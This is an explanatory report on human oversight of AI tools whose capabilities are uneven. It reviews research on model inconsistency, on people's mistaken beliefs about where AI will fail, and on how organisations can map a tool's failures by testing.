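# Human oversight of AI tools that fail in unexpected places

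## How AI failures differ from software faults

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people who can notice when an AI system goes wrong and act on it. An overseer may be a radiologist who checks a report that an AI tool drafted, a lawyer who reads a machine summary of a contract, or an engineer who watches error rates over a month and can take the tool out of service. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and many organisations arrange it where no law obliges them to.

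The AI tools discussed here are mostly learned models. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training on many examples. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which generates text piece by piece. Some of these models help to prove theorems but still miscount the objects in a simple picture. Researchers call this pattern jagged capability, meaning that a model performs well on some tasks but fails on others that people judge to be similar or easier. Overseers decide where to look partly by judging what is difficult, so with these tools they can look in the wrong place.

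### What oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions a person would need to do that.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. A button that does not work, or an objection that nobody reads, does not count. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. People lose it when they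 are exhausted, or when a job such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is too dull for anyone to stay focused. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and guard against unfair rankings may find that the two duties conflict.

Sterz and colleagues require all four conditions, so a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. Epistemic access is the condition most at risk when tools fail in unexpected places, because an overseer with a working stop button, a clear head and good intentions may still not know when to press the button.

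Later work has mostly added detail to this outline. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on job design. Attention and good intentions depend partly on whether the task is stimulating and whether the overseer finds it meaningful, and an employer can influence both. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for review after the event and for policy and governance. Most writers use the words more loosely, and a working overseer usually does some of each. Manheim and Homewood's more useful point here is that oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, since an audit of past decisions finds errors only if the auditor can recognise them.

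*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) also distinguishes taking part in a decision from overseeing it. A clerk may have to click "approve" before each decision takes effect, yet have no real chance to judge or change anything. An overseer, on this account, can step in without handling every case.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed framework. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and judges it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action is feasible with the time and resources available. These distinctions help with diagnosis, because a warning that never reached the screen calls for a different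 remedy from one that the overseer saw and dismissed.

Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-drafted report works in real time. A developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy over thousands of reports works at the systemic layer, where some failures first become visible. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adds advance oversight, in which a person sets the rules the agent works under and the conditions in which it must hand a decision back.

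### Specifications, repeatable faults and crashes

Failures in conventional software are comparatively easy to predict, detect and explain. A program usually comes with a specification of what it should do for each kind of input, and anyone can check an output against it. The same input in the same state tends to produce the same error, so an engineer can reproduce the error, find its cause and fix it. Engineers can often state the program's limits in advance. When the program fails, it often fails visibly, with an error message or a crash.

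Industries where failures kill people have turned these tendencies into rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys their practices. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that it always behaves the same way under the same conditions. The US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors, and has modelled thousands of potential failure modes, which are the recurring ways a system goes wrong and the conditions that cause them.

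A learned model has no full specification. Nobody can write down the correct summary of every contract in advance, so the developer supplies examples and feedback instead. This lack of a specification is part of the reason for having an overseer. Manheim and Homewood observe that designers can do without continuing human judgement only if they can define the system's limits and the relevant scenarios beforehand, as they do for a fuel injector pump.

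Learned models also vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one simulating customer service and the other covering general assistant work involving web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of the outcomes. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, including the newest, and models often failed at tasks they had solved in other runs.

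Rewording an instruction can also make a model fail. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, some models' success rates fell considerably, although the latest models did modestly better. The same models handled injected technical faults well, such as a tool that returned an error. An engineer used to conventional software would expect the opposite. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports how accurately two models from last year followed instructions about the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 fell from 96% accuracy on the standard test to 88% when it had to succeed across slightly varied versions of each instruction. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%.

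AI errors are hard to see because the model doesn't crash and its text stays fluent. A model can answer one question correctly, then give a plausible, confident and wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes this pattern as its starting point.

Current AI models still fail on easy tasks, though less often than earlier ones did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with four tries they solved at least one prompt in every group. When they had to answer every related version correctly on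 every repeated try, their average fell to 85.8%, which shows that they can do these tasks but not dependably. These results overstate how often a user would meet such failures, because the paper included only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026.

The contrast with software is easy to overstate, because large conventional systems surprise their operators too. Specifications have gaps, some faults appear only under a rare combination of timing and load, and a wrong formula in a spreadsheet produces a believable number without a crash. Flight software runs deterministically because aviation regulators insist on it and manufacturers pay for it, more than because it is software. Some of the variation in learned models also has mundane causes. Where a model had a setting for randomness, Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero, and they attribute the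 remaining variation to things like rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way busy servers group and schedule their work. Gaube and colleagues trace the human side of the problem through decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and Manheim and Homewood write that the difficulties of keeping a person in the loop are neither new nor unique to AI.

An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary program can usually trace it to a cause and use that to work out which other inputs will go wrong. When a learned model gives a wrong answer, that answer alone does not reveal which similar cases the model also gets wrong.

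### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how dependably a tool gets things right. Predictability is how well someone can tell beforehand which cases it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability, but it helps overseers to distinguish the two because a tool can be high in one and low in the other.

Suppose a legal department tests two tools by having each summarise the same 1,000 contracts. Tool A gets 100 summaries wrong, all of them among the 150 contracts that have amendments. Because the department knows this, a lawyer can remove every error by carefully checking those 150 summaries. Tool B gets only 30 wrong, but they are scattered with no pattern that anyone has found. Checking 150 of its summaries at random would catch four or five errors and leave about 25. Tool A makes more errors, but it gives the better result with the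 same amount of checking. To match that result with tool B, the department would have to check all 1,000 summaries.

Tool A's advantage depends on the lawyer checking the right cases. If nobody checks anything, tool B is better. If the rule for predicting tool A's errors is wrong, or stops holding after an update, the lawyer will check the wrong 150. Some errors also do more harm than others. The better choice depends on each tool's failure landscape, which is the pattern of its error rates and error types across all the cases it may be given, and on how much of that pattern the overseer knows. A headline accuracy figure leaves both out. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of standard tests of AI agents, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

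Greater capability does not necessarily make a model more consistent, either. In their results, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do a task and so varies more between runs.

A tool could make up for scattered errors by flagging its own doubtful answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task. They measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. Discrimination matters more to an overseer. A model that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an overseer choose what to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved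 on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where it has become worse in some of the most recent models.

### Jagged capability

People's abilities are uneven too, and whole populations find some kinds of task harder than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines jaggedness relative to people. A model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would count as smooth, even if it were better or worse than people at everything. Jaggedness therefore measures how poorly our experience with people predicts the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

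One of the people who coined the phrase "jagged frontier" dates it to 2023 in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. It comes from a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants realistic tasks, some with generative AI and some without. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, the tool improved a worker's performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, but performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points on tasks outside them. The consultants were highly skilled, and the two kinds of task looked alike.

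The experiment is out of date as evidence about present tools, because it used models from 2023 and the line between what AI can and cannot do has since moved. One Useful Thing notes that very hard mathematics was beyond AI until recently. The experiment's lasting result is that skilled workers with a capable tool did worse than they would have done alone, because the tool's wrong answers looked credible.

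In a more recent Stanford study, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (September 2026), Wang, Insulla and Montanari examined how far the problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI models. They built 270 puzzles of five kinds: reaching the number 24 by arithmetic, finding the shortest path through a maze, placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Each puzzle had between three and eight correct answers. They gave the puzzles to 521 people recruited online, and a hundred times each to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They compared difficulty on the 100 puzzles in the main part of the study, 20 of each kind.

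Among puzzles of the same kind, people and models largely agreed on which were harder. Their average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the models agreed with one another about equally well. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, but the models still agreed with one another, at 0.76 to 0.88.

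Both results can hold at once because the kinds of puzzle differ so much in average difficulty. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Someone who knows that one maze is harder than another for people can expect it to be harder for a model too. But they would be wrong to assume that a model that handles the arithmetic easily will find the mazes even easier. That assumption is an example of human projection, the habit of judging what is hard or easy for an AI by what is hard or easy for people.

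Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by effort rather than errors, because they had chosen puzzles that people and models can both solve reliably. They compared the median time people took to reach a correct answer with the median amount of reasoning text models produced on the way to one. Longer effort probably goes with a greater risk of failure, but the study does not establish this, and time and text length may not measure the same thing. The reversal also rests on only five kinds of puzzle, mainly arithmetic and mazes. It is good evidence that the order of difficulty can differ between people and current models, but weaker evidence of how often it does in office work.

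The study also found that when several answers were equally correct, the models' choices varied much less than those of the group of people. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same solution to a given Sudoku every time. But highlighting some squares or showing the board in mirror image shifted the models' choices more than people's, even though these changes left the correct answers unchanged.

An earlier comparison, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), did use human success rates. It tested models on 58 *New York Times* word puzzles, each attempted by 10,000 human solvers. Human and model difficulty correlated at only 0.28 to 0.42. Between 83% and 91% of solvers found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", which the models missed in 94% to 98% of attempts. The models were small and dated from 2025, so their particular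 misses are weak evidence about current systems, and the human solvers could use hints. The weak correlation still shows that the problem does not depend on Wang and colleagues' choice of proxies.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes, which may well operate together.

Training may favor some abilities over others. A developer's data contains a lot of some things and little of others, and each round of training adjusts the model in ways that help particular abilities. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a limited budget of adjustments and proves that the more the adjustments concentrate on a few abilities, the wider the minimum spread in how much the abilities improve. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, a demonstration for general readers, Bhatia (2026)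 trains a tiny language model from scratch on written-out solutions to the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game. The demonstration explores whether the model picks up the rules, which it is never given, by learning to predict the next symbol in a solution.

The rewards used in training may matter as much as the data. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, points out that developers can improve a model very quickly where a computer can check the answer and reward success, as in mathematics and programming. Business strategy offers no such signal, because it may take years to learn whether the advice was good. Toner adds that some work is easier than other work to put in front of a model. A codebase is already text, but most of what a university finance officer knows, such as which guidance is out of date and whom to call about an exception, is not written down. Morris and colleagues likewise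 suspect that training against checkable answers may increase jaggedness, while broader initial training data may reduce it. They propose measuring this and have not yet shown it.

A third proposal concerns the intermediate steps of a task. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an invented game in which every correct answer is known. In each round, the network receives four weights placed in five slots. The right prediction for the next round depends on the total weight in slot 1 and on a hidden switch. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it as it was. Tsiokos trained the networks only to make this prediction, then tested whether a simple classifier could read each slot's total from a network's internal state. Accuracy was 97% to 98% for slot 1 and 5% to 10% for the other four slots, whose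 totals were not needed for the prediction.

The networks had learned even slot 1 imperfectly, and their misreadings clustered near the cutoffs between low, middling and high. Their average error on ordinary sequences was tiny and would never have exposed the fault. On some sequences that Tsiokos constructed to expose it, the prediction was off by about 0.25, the full difference between the right answers with the switch on and off. Supplying the exact totals reduced the misreadings but did not remove every failure, so partly learned steps explain only part of the unevenness even here.

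Tsiokos's experiment is the most direct test of these causes, but also the furthest from practice. His networks are far smaller than a commercial language model, and he leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. Toner's account fits the broad record of the past few years better, but it is based on observation. From either, an overseer would know roughly where to be suspicious, such as work that no computer can grade or cases close to a threshold, but could not predict any particular error.

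### Whether it is shrinking

According to Toner, some people expect jaggedness to fade because once AI can do AI research, it can be used to fix whatever it is still bad at. She grants that they may be right, and that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. Her claim is about the period before then, when some abilities arrive years ahead of others.

Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness by expressing a model's score on each task as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and using the spread of those distances as an index. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, and the index fell to 0.91 because the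 puzzle score rose more than the mathematics score. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method.

Progress looks slower in broader measurements. Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of releases brought only small gains in overall reliability, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and barely visible on the general assistant tasks. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 80.1 percentage points for the worst of the 18 models to 7.6 for the best. Better models clearly have fewer lapses, but 73% of the wrong answers that remained involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less than it did on text.

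On this evidence, AI failures are becoming rarer faster than they are becoming easier to predict. An organisation that switches to a stronger tool can reasonably expect fewer errors, but it cannot assume that the new errors will occur where the old ones did or where its staff would think to look.

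## Why people misjudge where a tool will fail

Nobody can test an AI tool on every case before using it. A manager watches it handle a few documents and uses that impression to decide which work to give it and which results to check. Her impression may be accurate for those documents but not for others. Several of the main studies of this problem used models that are now obsolete, but the studies are still good evidence about how people reason, which has probably changed less than the models have.

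### Generalising from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people generalize from one case to another the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief about how likely a model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly, then revises it after seeing how the model answers a different question, *x*′. The function, written *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), gives the revised belief. The person then decides where to use the model, for instance on every question where they put its chance of success above some threshold.

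An ordinary benchmark leaves this out. Its designers fix the questions in advance and count the right answers. In practice people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore define performance under human deployment as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 if the model's answer to *x* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *h*(*x* | *f*) is question *x*'s share of all the questions people ask the model. The sum is the proportion of those questions that the model answers correctly. It rises if the model's answers improve or if people ask more of the questions it already gets right.

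The main example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A user of the first model soon sees that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only arithmetic and always gets the right answer. A user of the second may conclude that it can do mathematics in general. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets two thirds of them right.

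She still has 200 right answers to the first user's 100, and the formula doesn't count the extra ones. But if an unnoticed wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, provided neither is always right or always wrong. To study how often real users cause them, they collected 18,972 judgements from people online, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then gave a new estimate.

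For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that were likely to produce a change. A small language model trained on the survey could predict these changes fairly well. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it picked out the first 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the answer people saw was right. It predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people more likely to revise their view of how the model they were judging would do on difficult chemistry, while a right answer made little difference.

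The researchers then put the questions to eight models and scored how well the predicted beliefs matched each model's results. When confidence in a right answer and doubt about a wrong one counted equally, the most capable model, GPT-4, came first with 0.569. They also calculated the score for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer. For this user, doubt about a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as confidence in a right one. On this score, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first, at 0.392.

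This reversal is narrow, since GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90% and the gap at 99% is only 0.013. The scores rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs in them are predictions from the small language model. At the 99% setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model gets wrong, so it mostly measures how much people doubt those answers. The ranking matters less to an overseer than people's misplaced confidence, which on this reading was a little over 60% for all eight models on questions the models got wrong.

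The ranking and many of the mistakes are out of date, since all eight models are from 2023. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but lost track in an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right. Current models rarely fail at anything so simple, but inferring one ability from another has gone wrong elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "potemkin understanding", a term from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025). A model may correctly define a concept such as metaphor but fail to recognise examples of it, which a person who understood the definition would find easy.

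### Human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) attributes the pattern to what people already know about other people. If strong pupils miss an easy question 2% of the time and weak pupils miss it 20% of the time, then in a class with equal numbers of each, a miss is ten times as likely to come from a weak pupil. On a hard question, strong pupils might miss 50% of the time and weak pupils 90%, so a miss is only 1.8 times as likely to come from a weak pupil. Failing at something easy is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and by similar reasoning, succeeding at something hard is strong evidence of high ability. The statistical models behind standardised school tests use the same logic.

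It works because the questions that are hard for one pupil tend to be hard for another. Human projection extends that assumption to machines. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person judges the AI by its own record, and at 1 they judge it as they would another human. If difficulty for people has nothing to do with where a particular AI fails, then its failure on an easy question is no worse a sign than its failure on a hard one.

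One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People recruited online got 67% right on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, but it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody solved. Another 911 people then predicted how ChatGPT would do. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest.

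An overseer with these beliefs would spend their time checking the hardest problems. Because ChatGPT's errors were spread evenly across difficulty levels, checking the hardest fifth of the problems would have caught only about a fifth of the errors, no better than checking a random fifth.

A separate group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for the AI. This could mean people only partly project human difficulty onto an AI, although Dreyfuss and Raux attribute some of the gap to a general belief that machines are better at mathematics.

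In the next stage, participants saw the result of one problem and revised their prediction for another. They raised it more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. Difficulty made about half as much difference after failures as after successes, so the effect was weaker for the best-known version of the idea, in which one silly mistake ruins a tool's reputation.

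Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake in itself. Someone who knows little about a system has to start with some assumption, and learning its performance separately for every task could take much longer. Projection is useful when tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI, as was the case among puzzles of the same kind in the Stanford study. It is harmful when this pattern does not hold, as between different kinds of puzzle.

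### Using a tool for everything or for nothing

A person who projects fully places people and AI on one scale of ability. They therefore expect an AI that beats people at one kind of task to beat them at the others. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on giving some kinds of task to the AI and the rest to people, even where that would give the best results, and instead ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. A decision to use it for nothing can last indefinitely, because an unused tool produces no evidence that could change anyone's mind. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar tendency from earlier research, in which people simply decided that a language model could or could not do something.

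Dreyfuss and Raux then ran an experiment in which dividing the work was the right choice. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems one at a time, half from an easy set and half from a hard one. They assigned each problem to either a person or an AI and immediately learned whether the answer was correct. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After the 60 rounds, each participant chose who would do ten more problems from each set.

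Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. Others worked with the same AI, but their instructions called it a "black box" and avoided any comparison with a human. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the work to the AI, compared with 15% of the black box group. The best arrangement was to give people the easy set and the AI the hard one, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group chose.

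These figures come from the second run of the experiment, which had only 59 and 58 people in the two groups. In the first run, with groups of 150 and 159, the neutral presentation also led fewer people to give the AI all the problems. But it did not lead more people to the best arrangement, apparently because many had misjudged which set of problems was harder for humans. For the second run, the researchers labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school problems. The neutral presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in how many gave it all the problems remained after the researchers allowed for that.

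We can reasonably conclude that a human-like presentation can encourage overuse, but the exact percentages are uncertain. A majority in both groups chose the division of labour that full projection rules out, so most people evidently project only in part.

Overusing the AI also lost few correct answers here. Giving the AI all 20 problems would yield about 13 correct answers on average, against about 14 for the best arrangement. Giving people all 20 would yield about 10. With other success rates, overuse could easily lose more correct answers than underuse, so a general rule to trust the AI less, or to trust it more, would not have solved the problem.

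### Rejecting a good tool over a strange mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux studied the opposite error with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one on a prepared list and shows the answer, which staff have checked. When the match is wrong, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

Some of these mismatches look more sensible than others. In one pair of real exchanges, users asked which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install a seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person might have made the first mistake. The researchers assembled five such pairs, in which other parents had rated both answers equally useless but one a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

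Next, 905 current or expectant parents saw three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two bad ones. Half saw understandable mistakes and half saw strange ones. Strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Parents then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes and 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the following three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. That is only about 6 people against 15, so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

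Dewey measures similarity with a computed score that only partly matches a person's sense of it, so an odd mismatch is weak evidence about Dewey's general quality. Users rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. These parents lost little by turning it down, because the articles were good too. An organisation that drops a tool for the same reason may not have an equally good replacement.

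Two other studies measured both over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means overruling it when it is right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was highest among users who had last rated their trust at 9 or 10, and under-reliance was highest among those who had last rated it below 5. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested non-experts on an art task, where misleading advice cut their accuracy from a baseline of 51% to 34%. Those who coped better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42), which looks more like a general reluctance to follow the AI than an ability to spot its errors. Among professionals on a dermatology task, misleading advice reduced accuracy less, from 51% to 44%, and the trade-off was weaker.

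Misjudging a tool also affects how much work people put into each case. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited time among projects and spends less on each one the more capable she thinks the AI is. If she overestimates it, moving to a larger model can reduce the total number of successful projects over some range, because her effort falls faster than the model improves. If she underestimates it, a larger model still helps, but by less than it could. This is a mathematical argument about an assumed worker, so it shows only that the paradox is possible. Still, it suggests that people may check a tool's work too little if its reputation improves more than the tool does.

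### Whether experience corrects the error

In the 60-round experiment, most participants learned the tool's weak spots, even with the human-like presentation. But they had only two kinds of task to compare, clearly marked by colour, and they saw the correct result after every decision. Few workplaces provide anything like that, so people who use a tool every day may not learn where it fails.

People learn more slowly when one tool does several kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant that was set to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in varying order, and saw the correct answer every time. After each round they estimated how likely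 the assistant was to be right in the next one.

Their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, which gives the size of a rational change as

(outcome − current belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n*₀ measures how firmly the person held their initial belief. Someone who starts at 50%, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen eight answers, should move up by 5.6 percentage points after one correct answer. Participants typically moved about half that far. Biswas and colleagues calculated *n*₀ from what participants had said they would believe after one more right or wrong answer, so participants changed their beliefs less than their own statements implied they would.

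People's impressions of the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. A person who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect once the researchers accounted for the person's impression. The more accurate people thought the assistant was, the more often they let it answer for them.

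Biswas and colleagues treat judging the assistant afresh on each task as the rational ideal. That standard is probably too strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and a system that is good at one task is often decent at another. In this study, however, the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately, so a good impression from the picture questions was no reason to trust the assistant with grammar.

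Bad impressions spread in the same way. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI system made two kinds of prediction. When one kind had a systematic error, people trusted the system less and used it less for the other kind too, even though those predictions were the best possible. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A legal department may therefore trust its new assistant's contract summaries too little after seeing it get a calendar entry wrong, or too much because it writes good emails.

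Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students rated a general-purpose agent on five tasks. They trusted it least to draft email (3.10, compared with 3.85 to 3.95 for lower-stakes and advisory tasks), and email was also where they most wanted to approve its actions. They seem to have been responding to the risk that it would do something irreversible without permission. People can sensibly worry about that risk without knowing which tasks the agent is likely to get wrong.

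*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against a strong form of human projection. Participants, 577 American adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. They saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

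As expected, average bids fell as people saw more errors, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If people project strongly, errors on simple diagrams should lower bids more than errors on complex ones. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, but this difference could easily be chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. They also lowered bids among people who had seen five errors and rarely read or watch anything about AI, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

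Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's errors follow the pattern people expect and how clearly people can see that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but its limits are so plain that people rarely misjudge them. The pattern in this experiment was also fairly plain, because errors fell at one end of a short range from simple to complex. People may accept a tool that fails in odd places once they can see where those places are. The finding fits the smaller effect that Dreyfuss and Raux found after failures, and it weakens the claim that a mistake on an easy task is always especially damaging. It is less informative about oversight, because an average bid measures how much people want to use a tool, not whether they would check the right diagrams.

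In ordinary work the pattern is harder to see, partly because people get little feedback. An overseer who never checks the easy cases never finds the errors in them, and then not checking seems justified because no errors are known. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical study by De Véricourt and Gurkan, who show that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of how they choose what to verify and because they explore too little. People can also keep a false belief after experiencing the results directly. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

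What people learn about a tool can also go out of date. In another part of *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a series of decisions. People's performance dropped sharply, then only partly recovered. A supplier's update can change a workplace tool in the same way, and staff who have spent months learning the old version's weak spots may not know it has changed.

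## Finding where a model fails

People learn a tool's weak spots only slowly from everyday use. An organisation can learn more by testing the tool on cases with known answers. The aim is to produce a failure map, which is a written and tested description of where the tool fails, though necessarily an incomplete one.

Testing goes roughly in this order. Domain experts define what counts as a failure and how serious each kind is. The testers draw cases from real use, add more cases of rare types, and have the experts grade the tool's output. They then group the errors, search for failures the sample missed, and alter some cases slightly to see whether the tool's answers change. Last, they check each error pattern on new cases, because some will have arisen by chance.

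### Defining failure

A contract summary can misstate a liability cap, leave out a renewal clause or describe an obligation clumsily. Before anyone looks at the tool's output, lawyers should write down which of these count as failures and how serious each would be if nobody noticed it. A wrong liability cap may cost the company money years later, while a clumsy sentence only slows the reader down for a few seconds. The lawyers also need to agree on what every summary must contain, because graders can't otherwise mark anything as missing.

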